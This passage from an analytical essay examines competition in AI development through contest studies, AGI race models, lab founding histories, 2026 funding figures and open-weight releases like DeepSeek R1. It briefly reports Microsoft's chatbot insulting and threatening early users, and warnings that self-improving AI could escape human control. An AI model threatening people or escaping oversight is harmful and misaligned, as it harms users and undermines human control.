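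TopCoder divided the hundreds of entrants into "rooms" of up to 20 people, who competed with each other for rank and sometimes for cash. Every room in a division worked on the same problems, but some rooms had fewer people, partly because some programmers registered and didn't turn up. They knew neither the problems nor their rivals, so their absence was close to random. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms that worked on the same problem and accounted for differences in the programmers' skill ratings. Their data cover 9,661 contests, where a contest is one room working on one problem.

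Each extra programmer lowered a room's average score by 4.6 points, from a typical average of 283. By this estimate, a room of 20 would score about 8 percent less than a room of 15. Boudreau and colleagues attribute the drop to programmers trying less hard because each has a smaller chance of winning. The share of correct solutions also fell, by about 0.4 percentage points per extra programmer, though this estimate is less certain.

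Adding entrants hardly changed the best score in the room, because it also meant more attempts at an exceptional solution. Suppose each programmer has a 5 percent chance of finding one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 54 percent with 15 programmers and 64 percent with 20. With 20 programmers, it would drop below 54 percent only if discouragement reduced each programmer's chance to less than about 3.8 percent.

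Which effect is stronger depends on the problem. About half of the problems belonged to only one of TopCoder's 16 categories, such as geometry or sorting, and programmers could often solve them with a standard method. The others combined categories. One of them was to calculate the chance of scoring in a basketball game, which required geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 solved it. Boudreau and colleagues treat the combined problems as more uncertain, because it is harder to predict which approach will work and who will win.

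| Change for each extra programmer | All problems | One category | Several categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −4.6 | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Best score | −0.9 | −5.5 | +2.2 |

Boudreau and colleagues conclude that sponsors should open a contest to everyone only when the problem is highly uncertain. There is fairly good evidence that extra entrants worsen the best score on routine problems, but weaker evidence that they improve it on uncertain ones, where the standard errors suggest that the true effect could be zero.

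*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier theory in which every entrant tries less hard as the number of rivals grows. It shows that some experts may try harder, because they expect to face a better rival. The TopCoder scores show little sign of this. For each extra programmer, they fell by 9.4 points at the 90th percentile and by only 1.7 at the median. But scores can't go below zero, so low scores had less room to fall.

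We can't infer from these results what happens when a third or fourth AI laboratory enters a race, because almost all the rooms had 15 to 20 people. The programmers could choose only how hard to think for 75 minutes, while a laboratory also chooses how much to spend. A contest sponsor can use the best entry and discard the rest, but if any AI laboratory can cause a disaster, nobody can discard the worst result. Extra laboratories trying different approaches could therefore make both a breakthrough and an accident more likely.

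### Letting rivals read each other's code

In *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) used TopCoder to test the effects of openness directly. They recruited 733 programmers for a two-week contest on a problem from Harvard Medical School. The programmers had to write a program to identify which gene segments had formed each of 100,000 genetic sequences. They could submit as many versions as they liked, and the platform scored each one for accuracy and speed.

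Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided the programmers into three groups with similar skill ratings. In the closed group, programmers could see each other's scores but not their code. In the open group, everyone could read any program as soon as its author submitted it. The mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second.

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
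| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Openness reduced effort. In the open group, 14 percent submitted anything, compared with 19 percent in the closed group. Participants reported working an average of 10 hours in the open group and 14 in the closed group. If the 40 percent who didn't report their hours worked as long as those who did, the open group did about half as much work in total.

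Yet the open group produced the best program. Of its 33 active members, 30 read other people's code, and looked at an average of 34 programs each. They could improve the best program so far, while members of the closed group spent much of their time on approaches that never worked well. The median score was slightly lower in the open group, so the benefit went mostly to the leaders.

The open group also tried fewer approaches. Boudreau and Lakhani suggest that its members converged on those that already looked successful, which may be partly right. But much of the difference could come from lower effort, because the open group submitted far fewer programs and about one in five of its submissions tried a new approach, compared with one in 12 in the closed group.

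Each group had $1,000 a week in prizes, but the payment rules differed too. In the closed group, all of the money went to the five best programs. In the open group, half went to people whose code the top five said they had used, so the drop in effort may come partly from the smaller reward for finishing first. There was only one group under each rule, so a few unusually good programmers could have changed the results. The mixed group's best score, number of submissions and variety all fell between those of the other two, which makes a fluke less likely.

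Boudreau and Lakhani warn that openness won't always produce the best result. Openness worked well in this contest because programmers could keep improving a good approach. If everyone had copied an approach that could never work well, the closed group might have won.

The experiment also complicates Gan's result that full and immediate publication would slow AI development by removing the chance of a head start. In this contest, publication weakened the incentive to work, but each hour of work achieved more. Openness could likewise make AI laboratories race less hard while the technology improves as fast or faster.

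### What prizes for farm machinery achieved

Sponsors offer inducement prizes to get work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, looked for such work in the records of the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held competitions for farm machinery between 1839 and 1939. The Society received 15,032 entries and gave 1,986 awards. It announced most prizes a year in advance and tested the machines itself, sometimes on working farms.

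Brunt and colleagues found that prizes attracted more entries and that inventors patented more in the fields where the Society offered them. Most of the extra patenting came in the year of the show. The Society might have chosen fields that were about to advance anyway, so the researchers also looked at the years from 1856 to 1872, when prizes rotated between three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule. Inventions were unlikely to follow the same three-year cycle by chance, and the effects of cash prizes and gold medals were even larger in this period.

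Brunt and colleagues found no significant sign that inventors switched fields to pursue the prizes, which could have drawn them away from other useful work. Patenting rose even among people who never entered the competitions, perhaps because they learned from the prizes which problems mattered. Because the schedule was fixed, an inventor who knew that the next year's prizes would be for harvesters could also have saved an invention until then, which would look like extra innovation in the year of the prize.

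Medals had a larger effect than money. The average cash award covered only about a third of the price of one machine, but a medal showed farmers that the Society had tested and approved the machine. The Society could also refuse to reward hurried work. In 1877 it withheld a gold medal for a machine that cut and bound grain because none of the entries worked well enough, and a year later it gave the medal to an improved machine.

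The Society let inventors both patent their machines and compete for prizes. The Royal Society of Arts at first refused to award prizes for patented inventions. *Prestige and Profit* found that inventors with commercially valuable work usually chose patents over these prizes. A sponsor who asks inventors to give up control of their work may therefore attract mainly inventions with little commercial value.

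Prizes can also fail because the problem is too hard. According to Nesta, a British innovation charity, the Royal Agricultural Society offered £1,000 in 1852 for a cheap fertilizer as good as Peruvian guano, but nobody won it.

### Two prizes in AI

In 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team with the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a desert course of about 140 miles. The best vehicle travelled a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again in October 2005, and five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours.

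The contests attracted teams from universities, companies and garages, and gave them a deadline. Progress was very fast, but no similar group of teams worked without a prize, so it is hard to say how much of the progress the money caused. DARPA limited the danger by keeping the vehicles on a closed course and letting officials stop them by radio. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, went on to start Google's self-driving car project, so the contests also helped prepare people for a later commercial race.

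The ARC Prize, which began in 2024, was meant to get teams to publish their methods. It offered more than $1 million in total for programs that could solve unfamiliar visual puzzles, and teams had to make their code open source to receive any money. In the first year's contest, the best score on the hidden puzzles rose from 33 to 55.5 percent. MindsAI, the team with the top score, gave up its claim to a prize by choosing not to publish its code, so first prize went to a team that scored 53.5 percent and published its code.

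No team reached the 85 percent needed for the main prize. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent on a similar hidden set, using far more computing power than the contest allowed. OpenAI kept its methods private. The prize paid for a useful collection of public methods from small teams, but it couldn't get the leading laboratory to publish its own, for much the same reason that inventors with valuable inventions bypassed the Royal Society of Arts.

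### Why few teams may compete for a single reward

In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) model the race to AGI as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its own research but only the winner gets a reward. They conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part. They expect the number of serious competitors to stay small because AGI is hard to build.

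A simple contest with invented numbers shows why. The team that does the most research wins a reward of 100, and each unit of research costs team A 1, team B 1.25 and team C 2. B would never do more than 80 units, because 80 units would cost it 100, the whole reward. A therefore never needs to do more than 80 either. Neither can settle on a fixed amount, because its rival could then do slightly more and win, so in equilibrium each varies its research unpredictably between 0 and 80.

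C can't make a profit against them. To be sure of winning, it would have to do 80 units, which would cost it 160. If it did only 40, it would spend 80 and win 30 percent of the time, which would bring in 30 on average. C therefore stays out, and adding more teams like C would change nothing.

If AGI also needs a minimum amount of research, even fewer teams compete. With a minimum of 90 units, B would have to spend 112.5 to win 100, so only A competes.

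In real races, even a company in second place earns money from customers. This income resembles what Naudé and Dimitri call an intermediate prize, a reward for something short of AGI. They find that the possibility of such a prize improves the quality of research but also makes it more likely that somebody will build AGI, so public control becomes more urgent. In the example, if a team could earn an extra 20 from a less advanced system before reaching AGI, B could gain up to 120 and might return to the race.

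For safety, they recommend taxes and public procurement instead. A tax on AI reduces the reward and so discourages teams from competing. Suppose that AGI needs at least 60 units of research. Without a tax, both A and B can afford to compete. A 30 percent tax on the reward leaves the winner with 70. B would have to spend 75 and drops out, while A would spend 60 and stays. A tax above 40 percent would make A drop out too.

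A moderate tax could therefore end the race, but only by giving one team a monopoly on AGI. The tax would also have to apply everywhere, or a team in an untaxed country could take the lead. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that limits on resources can reduce safety spending when there are few firms, so a tax might do the same if firms had to pay it before the race ended.

In public procurement, a government agrees to buy AI systems and can decide what they must do and how companies must develop them. Naudé and Dimitri think this could coordinate the teams and reward cooperation, but they leave the design of such purchases to later research. A government could, for example, offer a contract to companies that work together on a system and let outside experts test it. Like a public AGI project, these contracts would help only if the government itself stayed cautious.

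### Can a sponsor compete with the winner's reward?

A typical inducement prize is tiny compared with what a leading laboratory might gain by winning the AI race. In Gan's main scenario with three laboratories, a one-month lead raises a laboratory's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. If the winner's reward is $100 billion, that lead is worth about $1.7 billion. Brunt and colleagues mention a $10 million prize for suborbital spaceflight, awarded in 2004. A prize of that size would compensate the laboratory for a delay of a little over four hours.

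Small prizes work better on people who have less to gain elsewhere. In the Harvard contest, the closed group shared $2,000 over two weeks and did roughly 650 hours of work, or about $3 an hour. Many of these programmers probably wanted to learn or to improve their public ratings, which employers such as Google and Microsoft used in recruiting. Only about a third of TopCoder's regular contests offered cash, and its executives saw little difference in performance between those contests and the rest.

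A laboratory might also value an award that helps sell its products, as makers of farm equipment valued medals. Since buyers can hardly judge an AI system's safety themselves, a trusted tester's approval could be worth much more to a company than a cash prize. But like other customer pressure, it would do little to prevent harm to people who aren't customers.

Government purchases are a more realistic way to influence the largest laboratories, because a contract can be worth billions and a company can lose it by breaking the safety conditions.

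### Prizes for safety work

A prize for safety research can be smaller than the winner's reward, because it can go to academics and independent programmers, for whom $100,000 is a large sum. They would also lose little by publishing their methods. Every laboratory can adopt a useful method, so the prize need not help one competitor overtake another.

Safety research also suits an open contest in some ways. Researchers don't agree on which approach will work, and the TopCoder results suggest that having many entrants does little harm to the best result on uncertain problems. A failed proposal for testing an AI system usually does no damage, so the sponsor can ignore it. The disclosure experiment suggests keeping entries private at first so that people try different approaches, then publishing them so everyone can improve the best ones. The mixed group did this and had the highest median score,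 although one group is too little evidence for a general rule.

Deciding who should win is harder. TopCoder could run each program through hundreds of tests, and the Royal Agricultural Society could measure how much force a plough needed. Nobody has an equally good test of whether a much more capable AI system will behave safely. A sponsor would have to reward something easier to measure, such as finding faults in existing models, and entrants might learn to score well on that measure without making future systems safer.

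Even a good safety method reduces risk only if laboratories use it. They may readily adopt one that is cheap and doesn't slow them down. But if a method would delay a release by a month, the laboratory still stands to lose the $1.7 billion in the example above, because the prize money goes to the inventor. In Gan's model, laboratories with better safety methods also race faster, which cancels about a third of the benefit. Prizes are therefore most useful for finding safety methods that are cheap and quick to adopt, while expensive or slow ones also need regulation or a large buyer that insists on them.

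## New laboratories and new money, 2015 to 2026

Most formal models of a race use a fixed number of teams. In the AI industry the number kept growing, partly because people who distrusted the leading laboratory founded their own. The release of ChatGPT then led companies and investors to believe the reward was much larger than they had thought, so they spent more. AI has improved faster since then, but too much changed at once to tell how much of this was due to competition.

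### Laboratories founded out of distrust

In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that was trying to build AGI. In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk in an email that humanity would almost certainly develop AI. If so, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). He suggested a nonprofit, so that the technology would belong to the world. In an email that November, which OpenAI later published, Altman planned to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The founders announced OpenAI in December.

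In 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, and that OpenAI existed because of this (Fortune, 2026). This is one side's testimony about a quarrel 11 years earlier, but Altman's email also shows that the founders wanted an alternative to Google.

The founders soon distrusted each other too. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". In September 2017, during talks about a for-profit company, his co-founder Ilya Sutskever replied that he shared this fear, and that OpenAI should therefore avoid a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. Musk wanted OpenAI to join his car company, Tesla. In an email quoted by Fortune (2024), he called Tesla the only path that "could even hope to hold a candle to Google". He left the board in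 2018. A year later OpenAI, which was meant as a counterweight to Google, set up a for-profit arm and became dependent on Microsoft, which invested $1 billion.

A group who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders, led by Dario Amodei, doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely. In an interview that Contrary Research quotes, one of them said the group believed that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, but that more computing power alone wouldn't give the models good values. The first belief meant that a small safety institute would soon fall behind, and the second that somebody had to work on safety while the models improved.

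Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. He said he wanted a more truthful alternative to OpenAI and Google, but Altman told the court that Musk acted out of jealousy of OpenAI's success, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Both men had reasons to flatter themselves in court, and a person can be both ambitious and concerned about safety.

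Other laboratories followed, including Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China, both founded in 2023. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

### How worry about a rival creates another rival

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic reasoned in much the same way. They believed that somebody would build advanced AI whatever they did, and they didn't trust the leader to build it well, so they thought the world would be safer if they competed. But a new laboratory needs money to keep up, so it needs investors and products, and the leader then has a closer rival. If the new laboratory's staff come to distrust it, they can leave to start another for the same reasons.

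Starting a more careful laboratory could backfire. Suppose the leading laboratory has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster when it reaches its goal, and the newcomer would have a 10 percent chance. If the two are equally likely to win, and only the winner can cause a disaster, the newcomer lowers the overall risk from 20 to 15 percent. But both laboratories now have a reason to hurry. If hurrying adds more than 5 percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk is higher than it was without the newcomer. The newcomer's founders can't measure that effect in advance, and they probably overrate their own care.

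If both laboratories can cause a disaster, and their failures are independent, the total risk rises to 28 percent even if neither hurries. The newcomer would have to cut the leader's risk from 20 to about 11 percent to bring the total back to 20 percent.

Anthropic's founders argue that a careful laboratory at the frontier can influence both rivals and governments, because rivals copy its safety practices and governments listen to it. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Anthropic told investors that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, while warning that more powerful AI is more likely to act in dangerous ways.

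In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement saying that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" because it is competing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists two Nobel laureates, a co-founder of xAI and a well-known advocate of faster AI development among the signatories. People with such different views are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The statement didn't include any tests of Anthropic's models.

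### ChatGPT and the size of the reward

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The model behind it was a modest improvement on those OpenAI already sold to programmers. Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not opened it to the public, partly because mistakes might damage the company's reputation. ChatGPT mainly changed how valuable people thought chatbots were. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. A chatbot that answered questions directly might also threaten Google's search business.

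| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2022 | *The New York Times* reports that Google's managers have declared a "code red" |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announces a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion |
| 3 February | News emerges that Google has invested about $300 million in Anthropic |
| 6 February | Google announces its chatbot, Bard |
| 7 February | Microsoft adds a chatbot to its search engine, Bing |
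| 8 February | Alphabet, Google's parent company, loses about $100 billion in market value after Bard makes a mistake in an advertisement |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude |
| 21 March | Google opens Bard to the public in the United States and Britain |
| 20 April | Google announces that it will merge its two main AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain |

These events fit the prediction that a larger reward makes companies hurry. *The New York Times* also reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI and to review products faster. Microsoft's chatbot insulted and threatened some of its first users, and within two weeks Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

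OpenAI was more patient with GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and then spent about six months testing and adjusting before release. But Microsoft's chatbot was already running on GPT-4, so the public had been using the model for five weeks when OpenAI released it.

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it. Amodei later said this was partly because he feared starting a race. OpenAI started one anyway a few months later, and Anthropic lost its chance to release a model to the public first.

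### The money in late 2026

Investors now value the leading laboratories more highly than most of the world's largest companies. Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a fast-growing company it can be far higher than actual revenue over the past year.

| Company | Latest large fundraising | Valuation | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $107.3 billion (November 2026) | $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $81 billion (end of October) |
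| OpenAI | $122 billion (March 2026) | $852 billion, and reportedly seeking $1.25 trillion | $50 billion (October, from an unnamed source) |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | $85.7 billion (June 2026) | $1.25 trillion (February) | – |

The figures for Anthropic come from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports OpenAI's March fundraising and SpaceX's value after it merged with xAI. Most of that value probably reflects rockets and satellites. OpenAI's revenue and the valuation it is seeking come from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

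Anthropic became the first specialist frontier laboratory to list on its own when it joined the Nasdaq on 19 November. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, and companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy another $26 billion worth in a private sale. Existing shareholders were selling about 24 million of the public shares, so Anthropic should receive about $105 billion before fees.

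News outlets called SpaceX's listing the largest ever based on the $75 billion it first raised. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports that the total reached $85.7 billion after SpaceX sold extra shares under an option for its banks.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone. But it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second.

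Laboratories rent much of their computing power, so a large part of the capital spending appears in other companies' accounts. The *Financial Times* counted about $725 billion of planned capital spending in 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, up from $410 billion in 2025. The *Miami Herald* reported that even Alphabet planned to raise $30 billion from investors by selling shares and securities that convert into shares, followed by a programme to sell up to $40 billion more.

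These companies also supply and own shares in one another. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing power from SpaceXAI, which makes the rival model Grok. Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic while selling competing products. In the Armstrong model, such links should lower enmity, since a company that loses the race still earns something from the winner. They probably don't lower it much, because each company would earn far more by winning.

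### What it costs to wait

A laboratory that delays a model loses sales and may lose customers to a rival. In September, customers of the expense platform Ramp put 13 percent of their AI spending into OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8 percent into Anthropic's Claude Fable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. Because customers can switch easily, a company that falls behind loses revenue quickly but can win customers back with its next model.

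Fixed computing contracts make a delay more expensive. A laboratory that can't cancel its contract can't save money by using fewer chips while it tests a model, as it could if it rented them by the day. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are available, which is almost half of its revenue in October. During a pause, it could still use the chips to serve customers or do safety research. But if customers lost interest in its older models, it would have to make the same payments with less income.

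Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments vary widely. Khaleej Times gives nearly $900 billion, and Mowshowitz roughly $800 billion. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* cites $475 billion over ten years, most of it under contracts that Anthropic can't cancel. The estimates may cover different contracts.

On the other hand, Anthropic can better afford to delay a release than ever before. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion in hand before the listing, enough to pay SpaceXAI's monthly bill for three and a half years. A laboratory about to run out of cash might have to release a model early to impress investors, but Anthropic isn't in that position.

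Investors' expectations may matter more than a company's ability to pay its bills. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which invested about $1.5 billion in Anthropic before the listing, told reporters that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". If the share price depends on this belief, a delay that costs little revenue could reduce the company's market value by hundreds of billions of dollars.

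Outside shareholders can't vote to force Anthropic to release a model. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust with no financial interest in the company can appoint a majority of the board, and that the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. These rules give its managers unusual freedom to accept losses for the sake of safety.

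The managers and staff have a great deal at stake, though. Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million. A 10 percent fall in the share price would cost them $23 billion. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, warns that founders and employees could unite to override the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model. The founders have promised 80 percent of their shares to charity, which should weaken their interest in the price, but WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* notes that the promise is voluntary.

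Going public has also made Anthropic more open. It must publish its results every quarter, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. These include falling behind competitors if it can't get enough computing power, and developing models faster than it can make them safe. Investors can use this information to punish slowness as easily as carelessness.

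Companies also compete for investors. When Anthropic first filed to go public, in June, its valuation had just passed OpenAI's for the first time, according to Fortune (2026). Analysts cited in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026) thought listing first could be decisive, because investors might not have enough money for two such offerings. By October, OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments from its investors before Anthropic's shares went on sale.

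### Did development speed up?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models released years apart. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and lasted a median of about seven weeks.

The leading laboratories have been very close, at least in their released models. In the Armstrong model, this is the dangerous case when capabilities are public. However, some changes of lead may reflect small differences that matter little to customers.

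If competition caused the acceleration, it did so slowly, since the acceleration began more than a year after ChatGPT. That is plausible, because companies need time to raise money, build data centres and train models. But several other things happened in the same period:

- **Funding.** Laboratories had far more money for chips and staff, and a single laboratory with no rivals could also have made faster progress with it.
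- **New methods.** In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Other laboratories soon built similar models, which did much better on mathematics and programming tests.
- **AI-assisted research.** Laboratories increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments, so each generation helps to build the next.

The best evidence on AI-assisted research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff over 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing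 power used for training did not cause the speedup.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress but called this very uncertain, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gave 1.4 times. The higher figure for Anthropic may be partly due to measurement error, if the tests understated how good its earlier models were.

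Even perfect data on money, methods and AI assistance would not let us isolate the effect of competition, because competition is one reason investors provide the money and laboratories automate their research. If we compared only periods with equal funding, we would remove part of competition's effect, but if we ignored differences in funding, we would credit competition with progress that the money might have produced anyway. Hill and Stein could compare ordinary laboratories with publicly funded groups that had less reason to race, but no comparable group works at the frontier of AI.

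Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing it would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. He may be right, but without that evidence outsiders can't check how fast the race is going or why.

### When money keeps competitors out

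Rising spending by established laboratories can keep new ones out. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. A start-up that wanted to match that spending would have to raise the money before it had any customers. A minimum cost of this kind shuts out weaker teams in Naudé and Dimitri's contest model.

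Some companies have already given up their independence. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build its own frontier models, but within a year Microsoft had hired most of its staff. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which can pay for its data centres. Large suppliers can also decide which smaller laboratories survive, because a company can't train a competitive model without chips.

This argument has limits. Investors gave Safe Superintelligence $1 billion in 2024 when it had no product, so well-known researchers can still raise enough to start. DeepSeek came close to the American frontier with much less money by using its chips efficiently and building on published work. Large budgets also haven't given any company a lasting lead, as the 17 changes at the top show.

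The high cost of entry has so far left several rich laboratories close together. It would probably make AI safer if it left one laboratory so far ahead that it could slow down without losing its lead. The cost may keep a sixth American competitor out, but it gives the existing five little reason to slow down, and those with the largest fixed contracts have more to lose by doing so.

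## Open-weight models and the pace of development

A company that can't afford to train a frontier model can start from an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, which tend to perform as well as the best closed models did about four to seven months earlier. Open models have made AI cheaper and given more people control over it. There is much less evidence that they have made the frontier advance faster.

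### Why sharing might bring rivals closer together

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the Armstrong model, argues that if laboratories shared more of their work, more people could immediately use what already exists. The effect on later research is harder to predict, because sharing saves researchers from repeating each other's work, but a company earns less from a discovery it can't keep to itself, so it may invest less. Bostrom thinks one laboratory choosing to share more would probably speed up progress a little, while a rule that made every laboratory share could speed it up or slow it down.

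He is more worried about the distance between competitors. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest. Suppose a laboratory has a working AI system and needs six more months to make it safe. With a year's lead it can take the six months, but with a lead of one month it would lose first place to a rival that skips the work. It would face the same problem if the safety method made the system much slower. If many teams are close to the front, at least one of them will probably go ahead without safeguards. Scott Alexander warned in an earlier essay, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), that openness could let the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research.

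Bostrom also sees benefits in openness. Openness makes it harder for a small group to keep the gains from AI for itself, and teams that expect to share in those gains even if they lose the race have less reason to hurry. Outsiders may also notice dangers that the developers miss, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether their system is safe than about whether it works.

The Armstrong model gives a rough way to compare the effects of openness on the leader's lead and on enmity, meaning what a team loses by coming second. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety in the model is its lead divided by enmity. If openness halves the lead and leaves enmity unchanged, it halves the leader's safety. Sharing methods can therefore make the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

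A laboratory might share its work now and stop when AI becomes dangerous, to get the early benefits of openness without the later risks. Ilya Sutskever suggested this in a January 2016 email that OpenAI later published, noting that openness also helped with recruitment. OpenAI did become much more secretive. But Bostrom points out that if a laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes, its rivals have no reason to believe that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

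### What each kind of openness gives away

Bostrom reaches different conclusions about different kinds of openness. He doesn't discuss weights, so the third row of this table extends his argument.

| What a laboratory shares | Likely effect on pace | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific findings | Other teams' research speeds up somewhat | The leader has less room to pause, which matters most near the end of the race |
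| Code | The same, and rivals spend less time reproducing results | The same |
| Weights | Others get a finished model at once, but not the method for building a better one | Outsiders can study the model, but nobody can withdraw it |
| Safety methods | Little | Good, if they reveal little else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Close rivals may hurry | Governments and the public have more time to prepare |
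| Goals and governance | Little | Rivals may trust each other more |

A laboratory that publishes a model's weights usually publishes a paper too, and outsiders can learn about the model's design by examining the weights.

### What DeepSeek published

The best-known test of these predictions began on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1. R1 reasoned at length before answering and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek published the weights under a licence that let anyone use, change or sell the model and train other models on its outputs. It described the training method in a paper but kept the training data private.

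DeepSeek gave a model problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics questions. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, the program scored them, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. With enough repetition, the model produced longer and more accurate reasoning. Four months earlier, OpenAI had shown with o1-preview that a similar approach worked, but it had not published the details.

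DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by training existing open models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares some of them with R1 on a mathematics competition (AIME) and a set of difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
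| The same, smaller | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| The same, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Anyone with a good computer could run a model with much of R1's skill at mathematics, although the smallest version lost most of it.

Other companies used R1 within days. Microsoft and Amazon offered it to their cloud customers, and the open-source platform Hugging Face began a public project to reproduce the missing parts. In China, Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models and released the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as a reason. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that some Chinese companies started building their own foundation models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed just six months to roughly match the best open models.

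### How investors, American laboratories and Washington responded

On 27 January, the chip designer Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company. Investors feared that laboratories would need fewer chips if they could train good models so cheaply. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power of o1, although its figure for o1 is a guess. It also says that many claims about R1's low cost were exaggerated. The large technology companies did not cut their spending. Meta, which had announced a 2025 budget of $60–65 billion three days before the crash, raised it in April.

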